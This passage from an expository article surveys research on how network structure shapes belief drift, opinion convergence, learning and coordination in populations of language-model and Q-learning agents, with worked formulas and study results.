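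The final belief in the false claims differed by up to 0.82 between models, but by at most 0.11 between networks for any one model. For example, groups of agents running the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 ended at 0.14, and groups running Gemma 3 ended at 0.79.

Dhayalkar's explanation is that the models don't simply average what they read. When Ann and Bob averaged their beliefs, the mean stayed the same, but here each exchange also shifts it. If the shift is $b$ per round, the population's mean belief after $T$ rounds is

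$$m(T)=m(0)+Tb,$$

until it gets close to 0 or 1. With $b=0.02$, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.9 after 30 rounds. The network affects whose views an agent reads, but if agents drift upwards whoever they read, it has little influence on where they end up.

Dhayalkar then fitted an update rule to each model and simulated 10,000 agents on 27 networks. The number of links and a standard measure of connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final mean. This is good evidence that the well-stirred assumption is adequate for predicting a mean belief when drift dominates. It is weaker evidence for the claim in the paper's title, because the simulations varied the average starting belief but didn't put believers and sceptics in separate parts of a network. The rate equations for majority voting and best-option learning failed under that arrangement. A shift of 0.11 can also matter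 in a close case, such as the groups of Mistral agents that finished at 0.47, just short of believing the false claims.

Here, committed agents making up 10% of the population moved the final mean by at most 0.15 and mostly prevented agreement. In the naming game, smaller committed minorities often converted everyone, probably because agents there lose points whenever they fail to match.

### Reading everyone at once

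Many experiments with language models call a network "fully connected" when every agent reads all the others' messages in each round, but this makes it a broadcast system rather than a well-stirred one.

In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents with assigned personas discuss contested political or social questions for ten rounds. They used three models and compared a complete network, a small-world network and one made of dense communities. They also ran the same agents alone, each reading only its own earlier replies. In 98 of 108 comparisons, the group ended with a narrower spread of opinions than the isolated agents. In 53 of the 108 group runs, every agent that still took a position was on the same side.

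The isolated agents, which served as a control, also lost 44% of their initial variance. Without them, researchers would have attributed all of the lost diversity to communication. The result also shows a limit of the well-stirred assumption, which makes encounters independent but not the agents' errors. Copies of one model may share a bias before they interact. Fadel and colleagues found one clear difference between networks, but those networks also differed in their number of links, so the experiment can't separate the effect of structure from that of density.

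Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether dense networks make agents more accurate. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) kept the agents, their first answers, the tasks and the amount of interaction fixed and changed only the network. Complete and hierarchical networks improved accuracy most, while ring and sparse ones improved it more gradually. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents answering exam questions did best with a moderate number of links, which spread good ideas without spreading every mistake. Both results are plausible if the value of a link depends on whether the agent at the other end is right.

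Results were also mixed when language models connected in Mason and Watts's networks searched for high-scoring spots. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), path length had no significant effect on the default model ($p=0.62$), but a modified version did better on networks with shorter paths ($p=0.003$).

A rate equation can still work for agents that read many neighbours, provided that it uses the right measurements of how they respond. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) studied agents deciding whether to share a post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. An agent with two sharers among four contacts may respond differently from one with ten among twenty, although the fraction is 50% in both cases. Equations that used only this fraction mispredicted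 how far posts would spread, and the error grew when agents had very unequal numbers of contacts. The error came from how the equations described the agents, so data on the network alone would not have revealed it. Once Baumann and Starnini measured responses separately for each number of contacts, mean-field theory predicted the results of the full simulations, including their tipping points.

### Q-learning with more neighbours

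The number of simultaneous links also matters for much simpler learners. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate $Q_i$ of the reward from each action $i$ and picks that action with probability

$$\frac{e^{Q_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j/T}}.$$

The exploration rate $T$ controls how often an agent tries actions that look worse. When many agents learn at once, each agent's rewards depend on what the others are learning, and their strategies may never settle. Earlier work found that failing to settle becomes the norm as the number of agents grows, but it assumed that every agent interacts with every other agent.

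Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, let agents play the same two-player game with all their neighbours, using one strategy for all of them and adding up the rewards. They prove that the strategies converge to a single equilibrium from any starting point if

$$T>\delta\,\rho(G).$$

The number $\delta$ measures how far the two players' payoffs are from cancelling out, and is zero if one player always gains what the other loses. The number $\rho(G)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, and equals $k$ if every agent has $k$ neighbours.

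One example is a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a tie gives one player 0.5 and the other −0.3, so $\delta=0.2$. On a ring of any size, an exploration rate $T$ above 0.4 guarantees convergence. On a complete network of 200 agents, the guarantee requires a rate above 39.8, at which agents choose almost at random unless the differences in total reward are very large. The equilibrium they reach also depends on $T$, and a low rate keeps it close to a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

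The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a random network of 150 agents where each pair has a 5% chance of a link, Leonte and colleagues' bound on $\rho(G)$ guarantees convergence with 95% probability if $T$ is above about 4.9. In their simulations, a $T$ below 2 was enough. When each pair had a 75% chance of a link, learning could fail with as few as 25 agents, since each had about 18 neighbours, compared with seven or eight in the 150-agent network.

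The effect comes from adding up rewards, so it doesn't show that well-stirred learners are unstable. If agents averaged their rewards over $k$ neighbours, $\delta$ would shrink by a factor of $k$, and the condition would become $T>\delta$ for both a ring and a complete network. A well-stirred agent that meets one partner at a time gets rewards on this smaller scale, so the number of agents and the number of possible partners drop out of the condition, as the number of links did for the reshuffled ring.

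### When the order of decisions is random

Agents may also differ in when they act. *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks* (Guo, Xiong and Gao, 2026) studies ideal reasoners who each make one prediction about a yes-or-no question. Each has a private clue that is right with probability $q$, sees the predictions of neighbours who went earlier, and knows both the network and the order. A network "learns" if the share of correct agents approaches 100% as the network grows.

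On the complete network, a random order doesn't help. Once the first two agents agree, the third has better evidence from them than from its own clue and copies them, and so does everyone after it. If the first two disagree, the process starts afresh. The chance that everyone settles on the wrong answer is

$$\frac{(1-q)^2}{q^2+(1-q)^2},$$

or 15.5% for $q=0.7$, in a population of any size. The problem is that later agents' clues never enter the discussion.

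Guo and colleagues repair the complete network by adding "guinea pigs", agents with only one link. A guinea pig that acts before its single neighbour has seen no other predictions, so it has to announce its own clue. If a member of the main network sees 50 such predictions, each right 70% of the time, the majority will mislead it less than 1% of the time. Later agents know that this member is well informed and follow it. The number of members with guinea pigs, and the number of guinea pigs each has, must both keep growing with the network, but guinea pigs can still be a negligible share of the population.

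A carefully chosen order can make a network learn too, but Guo and colleagues show that more accurate clues can prevent this. In their example, a central agent sees four private clues besides its own. Many others then see the central agent's prediction, one additional clue and their own. If each clue is correct with probability $q=0.7$, two clues that contradict the central agent outweigh its prediction (odds of 5.4 to 1 against 5.1 to 1), so these agents sometimes reveal new evidence. If $q=0.9$, the central agent's prediction outweighs the two clues by 116 to 81 and everyone copies it. The network then fails to learn only in the strict sense that its error stays at 0.9% instead of shrinking to zero.

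Networks whose agents learn in a random order hold up better when agents are removed. If an agent is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, removing any $k$ other agents raises this to at most $(k+1)\epsilon$, so a 1% chance of error can rise to at most 5% after four removals. Random order protects against dependence on one schedule, but it can't replace a network structure that keeps some clues independent.

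### Coordinators, roles and shared channels

Few working systems choose partners at random. Passaro and colleagues list three things that shape real networks of agents: a designer's plan, agents' own search for suitable partners, and differences in how active they are. The usual arrangements depart from the well-stirred assumption in different ways:

| Arrangement | Equally likely partners | Independent encounters | Two agents at a time |
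|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator with several workers | No | No | Often |
| Fixed roles, each passing work to the next | No | No | Yes |
| Shared channel that everyone reads | Yes | No | No |
| Social platform where agents follow each other | No | No | No |

With one coordinator and 24 workers, the coordinator takes part in every meeting, compared with 8% of meetings in a well-stirred population of 25. The coordinator's mistakes therefore matter far more than a worker's. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports this for fact-checking agents. Centralised networks made decisions immediately, but those decisions depended heavily on the central agent's competence.

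Fixed roles cause a further problem for rate equations, which track the share of agents in each state and so treat agents in the same state as interchangeable, even when their roles differ. If one agent writes a program, a second tests it and a third decides whether to release it, knowing that two of the three approve is of little use without knowing which two.

A shared channel gives every agent the same access to every other, but all of them read the same messages. A misleading early message can affect everyone at once, as an unlucky result did among Zollman's fully connected researchers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) describes agents that share a workspace on behalf of different users, such as developers' agents contributing to one code repository, and reports that separate agents often did worse than a single coordinator serving all the users. This comparison changes the number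 of agents as well as who communicates with whom, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the network.

Social platforms for agents come closest to a large, loosely organised population, but they aren't well mixed either. On one platform of language models, *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that 42.8% of follow links were mutual and that the agents formed tight clusters. Mutual links would be rare if agents in a large population followed others at random. Passaro and colleagues describe Moltbook, another agent-only platform, where hundreds of thousands of agents belong to communities with strongly hierarchical interaction. A few very active accounts can reach much of such a platform, but most pairs of agents never interact.
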